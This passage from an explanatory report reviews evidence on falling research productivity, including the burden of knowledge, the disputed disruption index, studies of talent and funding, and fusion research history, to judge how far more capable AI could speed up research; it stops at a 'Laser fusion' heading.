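Patent counts don't overturn the results for chips and crops, because there Bloom's team measured the technology itself. A company can get more patents per researcher while each doubling of chip density still takes more research than the last. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews Bloom's evidence alongside other studies and agrees that, for the most part, improvements in technology take more and more research. In an essay for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Clancy finds considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate.

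### Scarce ideas, weak institutions or limited minds

The decline in research productivity has several possible causes, and they have very different implications for AI. Researchers may have used up the easy improvements. Companies, universities and governments may have become worse at organizing research. Or people may be struggling to learn the growing amount they need to know before they can contribute, which would fit Bloom and colleagues' remark that inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams.

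If easy improvements are running out, more intelligent researchers would still face a harder search every year, though they might get through it much faster. If institutions are the cause, better management could restore some of the lost productivity without any AI, and AI might achieve little in organizations that can't use its ideas. If the cause is how much people must learn before they can do research, a machine trained on the whole literature could avoid much of the problem, and β for such machines would then be lower than the value economists have measured for people.

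Chip companies don't need a regulator's approval for each new design, but their research productivity fell at least as fast as that of drug companies, so cautious regulators can't be the common cause. A shift towards research that only protects a company's market position could affect both industries. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that a relative decline in public spending on basic science may have hurt research productivity across industries.

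A shrinking supply of ideas cannot easily explain, on its own, the recovery in new drugs after 2007. New scientific tools, changes in regulation or luck may have helped. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short essay from a forum on the study of progress, proposes that ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. It argues that growth has accelerated over most of history, so improvements in how people do research must usually have outweighed the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

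Yearly totals can't separate these causes, because knowledge, bureaucracy and the amount each scientist has to learn have all grown together. Separating them would require comparing researchers who work on the same problem but differ in their institutions or abilities. Comparing institutions is possible in principle, because they vary between countries and companies. But humans did all the research in these data, so there is no example of how productivity changes when a much more capable mind does the work.

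## Studies of papers, patents and scientific careers

Individual papers, patents and careers can help separate the possible causes of falling research productivity. They show details that yearly totals leave out, such as how long researchers train, how often they change fields and which earlier work they use.

The cause of any slowdown in science matters for policy as well as for AI. According to *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026), the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates.

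### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who later built the bottleneck model, argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that as knowledge grows, people have more to learn before they can add to it. They respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower area. Longer training leaves fewer years for research, and narrower experts depend more on colleagues. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

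In Jones's model, the knowledge behind a technology, such as aircraft, is a circle. Each inventor learns one arc of it, and a team can carry out an idea only if its members cover the whole circle. If each inventor covers 40 percent, a team needs three people. If the knowledge doubles while everyone learns the same amount, each covers 20 percent, and a team needs five. Narrower inventors also have fewer ideas, because they have less knowledge to combine.

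The model also predicts that training gets longer over time, but that it isn't longer in the fields with the most to learn. Inventors avoid fields that take a lot of learning unless the rewards there are higher, so they spread out until all fields pay equally well. It is then worth training for the same length of time in every field, and people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead.

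Jones tested this on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. He measured the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

| Measure | Change over time | Patents with more knowledge behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | More |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Fell by about 6 percent per decade | Lower |

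The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technology categories. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

Each trend could have another cause. Cheaper communication makes teams easier to run, for example, and employers may demand more degrees. The trends are harder to explain together. If there were no more to learn than before, longer training should have broadened people's expertise, but it narrowed. The data on age are the weakest evidence, because they cover only about 7.5 percent of American inventors, mostly people who hadn't yet assigned their patents to a company.

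Even if the burden is real, it may not cause most of the slowdown. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points instead to wasteful institutions and obstacles to turning ideas into products.

### The cost of changing fields

If learning is a serious limit, researchers should do worse when they move far from their earlier work, and this effect should grow as knowledge accumulates. In 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues, including Jones, reported both patterns in *Nature* and called the effect the "pivot penalty".

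Their study covered about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited before, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). About 7 percent of the papers closest to the author's earlier work were in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it. The penalty for moving away from earlier work has grown over the past five decades, and it appears in almost every field and at every career stage.

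Scientists might change fields because their old work is going badly, which would make the move look more harmful than it is. Hill's team therefore looked at unexpected events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a substantial penalty in those cases too. Newcomers may also get fewer citations because they are less known in the field. That probably explains part of the gap, but patents further from an inventor's earlier work also had less market impact, which depends less on academic reputation than citations do.

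This is some of the best evidence that the limits of one human mind slow research down. A machine trained on the literature of every field wouldn't be a newcomer to any of them. But it would still lack some things established researchers have, such as working equipment and practical skills that nobody has written down.

### The disruption index

The most famous study of the slowdown, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), examines how papers change the use of earlier work. It covers 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. In the study, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. If they cite both, the paper has consolidated existing knowledge.

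The index is:

(later papers citing only the new paper − later papers citing both it and its references) / (all later papers citing either)

Suppose a new paper cites two old ones. Over the next five years, five papers cite only the new one, two cite it along with an old one, and three cite only the old ones. The index is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. It ranges from −1 for complete consolidation to 1 for complete disruption. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful.

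Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 to 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. Titles also repeated more of the same words, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "enhance".

Yet the number of highly disruptive papers published each year barely changed. Average disruptiveness fell because scientists published many more papers that were less disruptive. If the index is right, far more research now yields about the same number of breakthroughs. This could be because the supply of breakthroughs is limited, or because more scientists are narrow specialists.

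Park and colleagues doubt that easy discoveries are running out, because different fields would be unlikely to use them up at similar rates. This argument is weak, since an error in the citation records could also affect every field at once. They have better evidence that scientists are struggling to keep up with the literature. Scientists increasingly cite their own work, older work and the same few famous papers, and papers that draw on such a narrow range tend to be less disruptive. But growth in a field's stock of knowledge was associated with more disruptive papers and less disruptive patents, whereas a simple version of the burden of knowledge would predict less disruption in both.

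### The dispute over missing references

Missing reference lists can inflate the index. In the worked example, if a database loses the new paper's reference list, the three papers that cite only the old work drop out of the calculation, and the two that cite both seem to cite only the new paper. The score becomes 7/7, so an ordinary paper looks as disruptive as possible.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden them from the published charts. When Holst's team checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents that supposedly had no references, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. (The papers came from a different, open database.)

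A few false scores of 1 can change an average a lot. If 10 percent of early papers falsely score 1 and the rest average zero, the average is 0.1. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 1 percent, the average falls by 90 percent even though science hasn't changed. When Holst's team removed the papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

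Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a fifth of the works that they could classify in the open database were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and even children's books, which have no references. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team checked, 48 were also in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had correct references there. The hand check therefore provides little evidence about errors in the original data on papers. Some famous papers really do cite nothing, so removing every paper without references also removes some breakthroughs.

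In the more important test, which allows for papers without references, a decline remains. Using a statistical adjustment that Holst's team had proposed, Park and colleagues still find a fall of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the first figure to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But it is less than a quarter of the unadjusted fall of 0.36 in the physical sciences. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the adjustment also allows for other changes in how scientists publish and cite. Still, the decline now looks much smaller than the original charts suggested.

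*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critics had softened their title to claim only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still says that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, though it adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says more than 100 studies have found falling disruptiveness, some without using citations. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

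Correct reference lists wouldn't remove every problem. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists. If the paper in the example had cited 40 old papers instead of two, many more later papers would have cited at least one of those 40, which would have lowered its score. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen's reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) defends the index, finding that the length of the reference list has no separate effect after accounting for two components of the score.

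The index may also be poor at identifying breakthroughs. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested it and seven alternatives on papers associated with major prizes and other honours. The standard index ranked a Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen other paper only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while a simple citation count did so more than 99 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours citation counts, because prizewinning papers are nearly always famous and needn't be disruptive.

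These doubts also affect research on teams and careers. A well-known 2019 study used the index to argue that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. If so, the larger teams that the burden of knowledge requires would also make research less disruptive. But in October 2026, Huang and Xie argued that large teams only look less disruptive because they cite more references, and other researchers replied that Huang and Xie's own index has the opposite bias. A 2026 article in *Science* linked longer academic careers to less disruptive work. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject that conclusion because scientists cite one another for many social reasons.

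### Crowded fields and Nobel-winning discoveries

Johan Chu and James Evans studied crowding directly in a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. The list of the most-cited papers also changes less, and new papers rarely join it. Chu and Evans also found less disruption in larger fields, but only that result depends on the disputed index.

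"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) suggests that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known work, so no new idea gets enough attention to catch on. If so, adding researchers to a large field could slow the spread of its best ideas. But large fields also tend to be older and may have fewer important discoveries left, in which case fewer new ideas would catch on even if readers could keep up.

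A machine that could read every new paper carefully might find the neglected ones and so partly reverse the effects of crowding. But people would still have to notice its recommendations and fund the work. AI could also make crowding worse. One study mentioned in FQxI's *Risky Business* found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important, instead of using citations. Ninety-three physicists judged 1,370 pairs. They rated the discoveries of every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s below those of the worst decade between the 1910s and the 1930s. Chemists and medical researchers saw perhaps a small improvement in the second half of the century.

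Even steady quality would be disappointing. The number of scientists grew enormously, so their best work should have improved if discoveries were as easy to make as before. The result in physics fits the view that the field's most important discoveries, such as those in quantum mechanics, came early. But older discoveries have also had more time to prove their importance, and physicists have learned from textbooks to admire them. The survey can't show whether there were fewer great discoveries to make or people had more difficulty reaching them.

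### What a mind with many fields could recover

In his later paper on AI, Jones suggests that its ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage. His earlier model gives a way to estimate how large this advantage might be. In the model, the rate at which a person has ideas rises with the breadth of their knowledge raised to some power, but Jones gives no value for that power. If each human expert knows a fifth of what a problem requires, someone who knew all of it would have ideas about 2.2 times as often with a power of 0.5, and five times as often with a power of 1.

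In the model, β, which measures how fast proportional progress gets harder, is also the sum of two parts. One reflects how past discoveries change the opportunities that remain, and the other reflects how much expertise narrows as knowledge grows. A machine that could learn everything would face only the first part. If narrowing accounted for half of the whole-economy β of 3.1, machines would face a β of about 1.55, and the same growth in research effort would sustain twice the growth in technology. If narrowing accounted for none of it, β would stay at 3.1, although machines might still do more research. Nobody has measured the split, and it can't be worked out from national totals because both parts affect growth in the same way.

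The patent trends and the pivot penalty are the best evidence that the second part is greater than zero. The physicists' ratings point more towards a lack of opportunities, while the citation patterns in large fields point towards crowding. The disruption index doesn't clearly support any of these explanations. Some studies have found that disruptiveness has risen in young fields such as AI, but this could be because there is more left to discover in a young field or because there is less to learn.

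People could also lighten the burden of knowledge without AI. Jones mentions better teaching and scientific revolutions that replace many separate facts with a simpler theory. A very able mind might help produce such a theory, which would make human researchers more productive too.

Fusion seems like a field where broader knowledge would help, because a reactor designer has to combine plasma physics, superconducting magnets, materials science and the chemistry of tritium. But none of these studies measured how much specialisation slows fusion research. Fusion laboratories could test this by giving AI systems and human specialists some problems within one field and others that combine several. If the AI systems' advantage were much larger on the combined problems, narrow human expertise would probably be an important cause of the delay. If their advantage were about the same on both, their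 breadth would matter less than their speed or skill.

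## What more talent and more researchers have achieved

People differ greatly in ability, and occasionally a country gains hundreds of scientists or billions of dollars for research at once. Since nobody has compared human scientists with a much more intelligent species, these cases are the closest thing to an experiment on the marginal returns to intelligence. They also give some idea of λ, the parameter for how well research effort adds up when many people work at the same time.

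### Olympiad scores and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students, up to six from each country, attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics doctorates, publications and honours up to 2015.

The average score was 16 out of 42. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. At those rates, a participant with a perfect score would publish about twice as much as one with an average score and receive three times as many citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

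The gap was much wider for the highest honours. Among people with mathematics doctorates, Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading programmes. That ratio is imprecise because only about 0.2 percent of Olympiad participants, or roughly ten people, won the prize, but it suggests that ability matters more for exceptional work than for routine papers.

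A score at 18 reflects practice as well as ability. A high score may also help a student get into a good university or give them the confidence to continue, effects that Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test directly. Contest problems also have known solutions that a student can find in hours. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, thought young people who were serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. This makes the correlation between scores and later research more striking, but it could come from enthusiasm for mathematics as well as talent.

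Talented people also need somewhere to work. Participants from low-income countries published 34 percent less mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics doctorate. The medallists among them were no more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Perhaps they had weaker universities, needed to earn money sooner, or had cared about the contest mainly as a way into a good university.

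Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if everyone from poorer countries had matched their rich-country equivalents, the whole group would have had about 10 percent more publications and 17 percent more citations. This would be a useful gain, but far less than a tenfold acceleration. The estimate leaves out people who never reached the contest. There are probably many of them, since rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but 64 percent of the gold medallists.

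### Differences within the top 1 percent

François Chollet's examples of great scientists with unremarkable IQs suggest that ability may stop mattering above some level. The best-known test of this is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. It gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance test. The SAT is meant for people four or five years older, so it separates the very able children from the extremely able.

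*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that about 25 percent of children in the top 1 in 100 went on to earn a doctorate by age 33, counting degrees in law and medicine. The share was just over 30 percent for the top 1 in 200 and more than 50 percent for those with mathematics scores in the top 1 in 10,000. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that in two groups from the top 1 in 10,000, 15 percent and 9 percent held at least one patent, compared with about 1 percent of American adults.

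The psychologists tested the three groups in different years, so some of the difference in doctorates could be due to changes over time. But the pattern also appears within groups. Among more than 2,300 participants in the top 1 percent, those in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to earn a doctorate, publish scientific work or hold a patent. Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed the wider research in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* and found little consistent evidence for a threshold.

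One way to reconcile this with Chollet's examples is that a test score is only a rough guide to scientific ability. An earlier American study of gifted children, which Lewis Terman began in the 1920s, rejected Luis Alvarez and William Shockley because they scored too low on a test that relied heavily on verbal skill. Both later won Nobel Prizes in physics. More ability can raise the odds of a discovery at every level, even if it is still very hard to predict who will make one.

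Schooling accounts for some of the effect. The study offered its participants special teaching, and Wai and Brown describe research in which those who had more scientific and technical opportunities before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability. But differences in formal education can't explain all of it. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares 1,586 participants whose highest degree was at the same level, and the share with a patent or scientific publication still rose with childhood score.

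Lubinski and Benbow also followed people who had entered leading American graduate programmes in science, mathematics and engineering. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 percent of them held patents, compared with 19 percent of those who had been in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics as children. Entering one of these programmes therefore predicted patents better than an extraordinary childhood score did, which suggests that much besides talent matters. Many of the high-scoring children never went into research. Four decades on, only 4.1 percent of participants in two of the study's groups had tenure at a major research university, according to the abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015).

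### The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians

The collapse of the Soviet Union added able researchers to American mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008 those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for American mathematicians. They had also worked in near isolation for decades, so they knew things Americans didn't. For example, Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help, but a Soviet visitor knew how to approach it.

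In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians in fields popular among Soviet mathematicians, such as differential equations, with those in fields the Soviets had neglected, such as statistics. The first group's output fell after 1992. An American whose mix of fields exactly matched the Soviet mix would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, a loss of around a third. Few overlapped that closely, so the typical loss was much smaller. Americans in the affected fields were also more likely to change institutions, and some stopped publishing.

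Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers American mathematicians would have published without the Soviet arrivals, to see whether American mathematics as a whole had gained. They based one estimate on careers before 1992 and another on the whole period from 1978 to 2008.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from Americans without the arrivals | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Actually published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
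| Published by Soviet émigrés in the US | 371 | 433 |
| Change in the total | −2.5 percent | +3.8 percent |

Neither change in the total is statistically significant. Citations rose by about 4 percent, which could also easily be chance.

These figures allow a rough calculation of λ. Judged by citations to their work in the late 1980s, the émigrés added about 2.7 percent to American mathematical talent. Total output should therefore have risen by about 2.7 percent if λ were 1, and by about 1.3 percent if λ were 0.5. Each estimate in the table has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so the first implies a λ below about 0.5, while the second is compatible with anything from zero to well above 1. The first also comes from a model that was far off elsewhere, since the Americans least exposed to Soviet competition published 39 percent more than it predicted. The data rule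 out only a large increase in the number of papers.

A more basic problem with reading this as a measurement of λ is that the number of mathematics posts hardly changed. Doctorate-granting departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so many of the newcomers took posts that Americans would otherwise have held. Research effort therefore grew much less than the number of newcomers suggests.

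But this makes the episode a fairly good test of what happens when talent improves and everything else stays the same. Although mathematicians don't need reactors or lasers, they still ran short of posts, journal space and readers. The losses were also larger in countries whose mathematicians published more in international journals, which suggests mathematicians were competing for attention as well as jobs. AI systems wouldn't need professorships, but in fusion they would have to share the existing machines with everyone else who has an idea to test.

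### What extra research money buys

Studies of funding come closer to measuring the effect of more research effort. This effect is hard to isolate because governments give more money to promising fields, which would have advanced faster anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by using quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health reviews applications. These quirks gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies.

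This effect is mostly indirect, so counting only a laboratory's own inventions would miss most of the benefit. SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, describes a related analysis of 365,380 grants in which 8.4 percent led directly to a patent, but 30.8 percent produced research that companies' patents cited.

The result shows that more money buys more invention, which rules out a λ of zero if patents are a fair measure. Getting an actual value takes one more number. When output is proportional to S^λ, where S is research effort, an extra dollar yields λ times as much as the average dollar:

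λ = patents from an extra dollar / patents from the average dollar

λ would be about 0.77 if the average $10 million produced three patents, and 0.23 if it produced ten. Nobody can observe the average directly, because that would require knowing how many of the patents would exist if the government had never funded medical research.

It is also expensive to move scientists to new problems. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied National Institutes of Health grants offered for particular topics and found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to get researchers to change direction even slightly. Those who did respond were often unusually productive, which may have made up for the cost. AI systems trained on every field's literature would probably be cheaper to redirect.

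The evidence therefore puts λ between slightly above zero and about 1, too wide a range to be much use in a forecast. In the earlier example of a target 30 years away, ten times the effort cuts the wait to 3 years if λ is 1, but only to about 17 years if λ is 0.25. These studies also involve changes much smaller than a tenfold increase.

### Crash programmes

People who think fusion needs more effort often cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo, while sceptics cite the American "war on cancer". Each programme increased money, talent and urgency together, so we can't separate out the effect of intelligence. The programmes are more useful for seeing which steps a determined government could speed up.

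| Programme | Known at the start | What money and talent bought | What was hard to shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Uranium can fission, and a bomb would need a manageable amount of it | Several ways of making bomb material, all tried at once | Building the plants and producing enough material |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | The laws of motion, and rockets able to put a person in orbit | A huge workforce, new rockets and extensive ground tests | Building and flying the spacecraft |
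| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | The virus's genome, a good target protein and working vaccine methods | Large trials, and factories built before the results were in | Waiting for people in the trials to catch the virus |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | Some treatments, but not what makes most cells cancerous | Laboratories, training and clinical trials | Basic discoveries and years of following patients |

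The Manhattan Project spent extra money to save time by deliberately duplicating work. Its leaders didn't know which method of separating uranium would work best, so they built plants for several, and made plutonium as well. Suppose each of three methods has an independent one-in-three chance of success. Trying all three at once gives a 70 percent chance that at least one works, in the time it takes to try one. Much of the effort is wasted, so the return per researcher is low, but trying the methods one after another would take up to three times as long.

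The project also ran into a problem that its exceptional physicists hadn't settled by thinking. They had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it emitted too many neutrons for this to work. The laboratory at Los Alamos turned to a much harder design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium inwards, and tested it successfully about a year later. The physicists couldn't make the crucial measurement until a reactor had produced the samples, but once they had the result, their ability and resources helped them recover much faster.

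The Apollo program offers some support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good planners can do without some tests. Engineers had expected to test the stages of the Saturn V rocket one by one over several flights. NASA instead launched the complete rocket on its first flight, in 1967, and it worked. That success depended on extensive ground testing, and people had to build the rocket either way.

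The Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest case in which design took up very little of the schedule. Moderna and its government partners finalised their vaccine's design within two days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020, so designing it instantly would have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, nine months after the first volunteer received a dose. However, the design was quick only because researchers had already spent years working on related viruses and the vaccine method, and much greater intelligence might have shortened those years considerably.

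Cancer research lacked that preparation. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke. Researchers had to discover what cancer was at the level of genes, and it turned out to be many different diseases. Greater intelligence might have helped more here than in the vaccine trials, because there was so much researchers didn't understand, but they would still have had to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment had worked.

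Four famous programmes chosen with hindsight can't establish a general rule, but they do suggest that crash programmes work best when the basic science is in place and the goal is clear. By that standard, fusion looks more like Apollo than like cancer research. One important difference is that NASA didn't have to make trips to the Moon cheap and could throw away a rocket after each flight, whereas a fusion plant has to sell electricity at a price people will pay.

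### From the ablest people to abler minds

The argument for extending these results beyond the human range is that the benefits of ability continue up to the top 1 in 10,000 people, with no sign of running out, and seem to grow as the achievement gets harder. If differences between people with nearly identical brains matter this much, a mind well above the human range might do things that no number of ordinary mathematicians could.

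Prizes and professorships measure success against rivals. Mathematicians award at most four Fields Medals every four years, however good the candidates are. So gold medallists' fiftyfold advantage in winning one doesn't show that they advance mathematics 50 times as fast. Publications and citations are less strictly limited, but the Soviet episode suggests that researchers compete for those too.

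Extending the trend also requires a guess about its shape. An increase of 11 points in Olympiad score, which is one standard deviation, goes with about 60 percent more citations. A mathematician ten standard deviations above the average participant, far beyond what the contest could measure, would receive about 110 times as many citations as that participant if each standard deviation multiplies citations by 1.6, but only 7 times as many if each adds the same fixed amount. At a perfect score, the two assumptions give about 3 times and 2.4 times as many, so it is hard to tell from the existing data which is right.

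Mathematics is also close to the best case for intelligence, because nearly all the work is thinking. The patent results suggest that ability still helps when people have to make something that works, but none of these studies followed the most able people into a field where each test needs a machine that takes a decade to build. We can reasonably expect minds beyond the human range to be better than any person at the theory, design and analysis in fusion research. But we can infer almost nothing from differences between human mathematicians about how many machines and long tests such minds could do without.

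## The record of fusion research since the 1950s

The history of fusion research is more direct evidence than the careers of mathematicians, because it includes the waits for money, parts and new machines. Fusion devices improved almost a million-fold between 1957 and 1995, as measured by the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The tokamak record hasn't risen since. By a rough count, misunderstandings of how plasma behaves caused four of the ten largest delays, and problems with money, management and construction caused the other six.

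### The rise of the triple product

The triple products in this table are in keV seconds per cubic metre and come from Wurzel and Hsu. Ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹.

| Year | Device | Triple product | Main reason for the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | Starting point |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | A new idea, the tokamak |
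| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Stronger magnets, which can hold denser plasma |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Frozen fuel pellets fired into the plasma |
| 1991 | JET, a European machine in Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | A much bigger machine |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | A big machine with powerful heating beams |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record doubled about every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling time was about 1.2 years until 1984 and about four years after that. But the later gains were more useful than this slowdown suggests. Alcator C's plasma was at only 1.5 keV, far too cold to ignite, while the later TFTR's reached 43 keV.

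Fusion research had its first big setback in 1958. In January, British scientists announced that their ZETA device had probably produced fusion by heating its plasma. They withdrew the claim a few months later, after finding that instabilities had accelerated some of the nuclei, so the neutrons they had detected weren't a sign of great heat. Through most of the 1960s, plasmas in nearly every type of device leaked heat much faster than physicists had hoped.

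Soviet physicists then reported far better results from the T-3 tokamak. Many Western physicists doubted them until a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969 and used it to measure its plasma temperature. Princeton soon rebuilt its large stellarator as a tokamak. The new idea convinced the rest of the field only after physicists had built a working machine and measured its results in a new way.

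In 1982, physicists at the German tokamak ASDEX unexpectedly found that above a certain heating power, plasma suddenly holds its heat about twice as well, a state they called H-mode. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that nobody could reliably predict the necessary power until physicists in Lausanne published a model in 2026. In the meantime, engineers could still design new tokamaks by using formulas fitted to results from old ones. A much more capable theorist might have predicted H-mode before 1982, or found something better.

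TFTR's designers hoped to reach scientific breakeven, a fusion gain (Q) of 1. But in the early 1980s, researchers learned that stronger heating makes plasmas hold their heat less well. TFTR's best gain was 0.28, in 1994. In 1997, JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.63. Both figures count only the heating power that enters the vacuum vessel as input.

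### Three decades without a tokamak record

JET began operating in 1983, and no larger tokamak operated until 2023, when JT-60SA in Japan produced its first plasma. JT-60SA is still at an early stage. In between, researchers mostly used machines that were too small to break the record or had other purposes.

On 30 September 2016, Alcator C-Mod at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set a record for average plasma pressure in a tokamak. It was the machine's last day of operation, because the Department of Energy had ended its funding. The triple product was less than a tenth of TFTR's, since such a small plasma loses its heat quickly. But *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) describes the run as a step towards the compact tokamaks of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company founded by people from MIT.

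JET returned to deuterium–tritium fuel in 2021 and 2023. It released 59 and then 69 megajoules in single runs, each a record at the time for total energy from one fusion experiment. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, again relative to the heating power entering the vessel. Wurzel and Hsu point out that JET's scientists wanted long, steady plasmas to prepare for ITER and weren't trying to beat their old gain. Tokamaks elsewhere also sustained plasmas for longer. In early 2025, China's EAST kept one going for 1,066 seconds and France's WEST for 1,337. A power plant needs long runs, but the triple product doesn't include how long a run lasts.

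The leading stellarator, Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, shows what better computation can do. Early stellarators leaked heat badly. In the 1980s, German physicists used computers to search for a magnetic field that would leak less, and the field they found required twisted coils that nobody would have designed by hand. In 2017 the machine reached a triple product of 6.2 × 10¹⁹, the highest for any stellarator in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation but only about a thirteenth of TFTR's. In May 2025 it set a record for long plasmas by sustaining a high triple product for 43 seconds. It has no measured fusion gain because it doesn't use tritium.

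Building those coils was much harder than calculating them. Many failed their tests and had to go back to the manufacturers. The machine started in December 2015, about nine years late.

### Laser fusion

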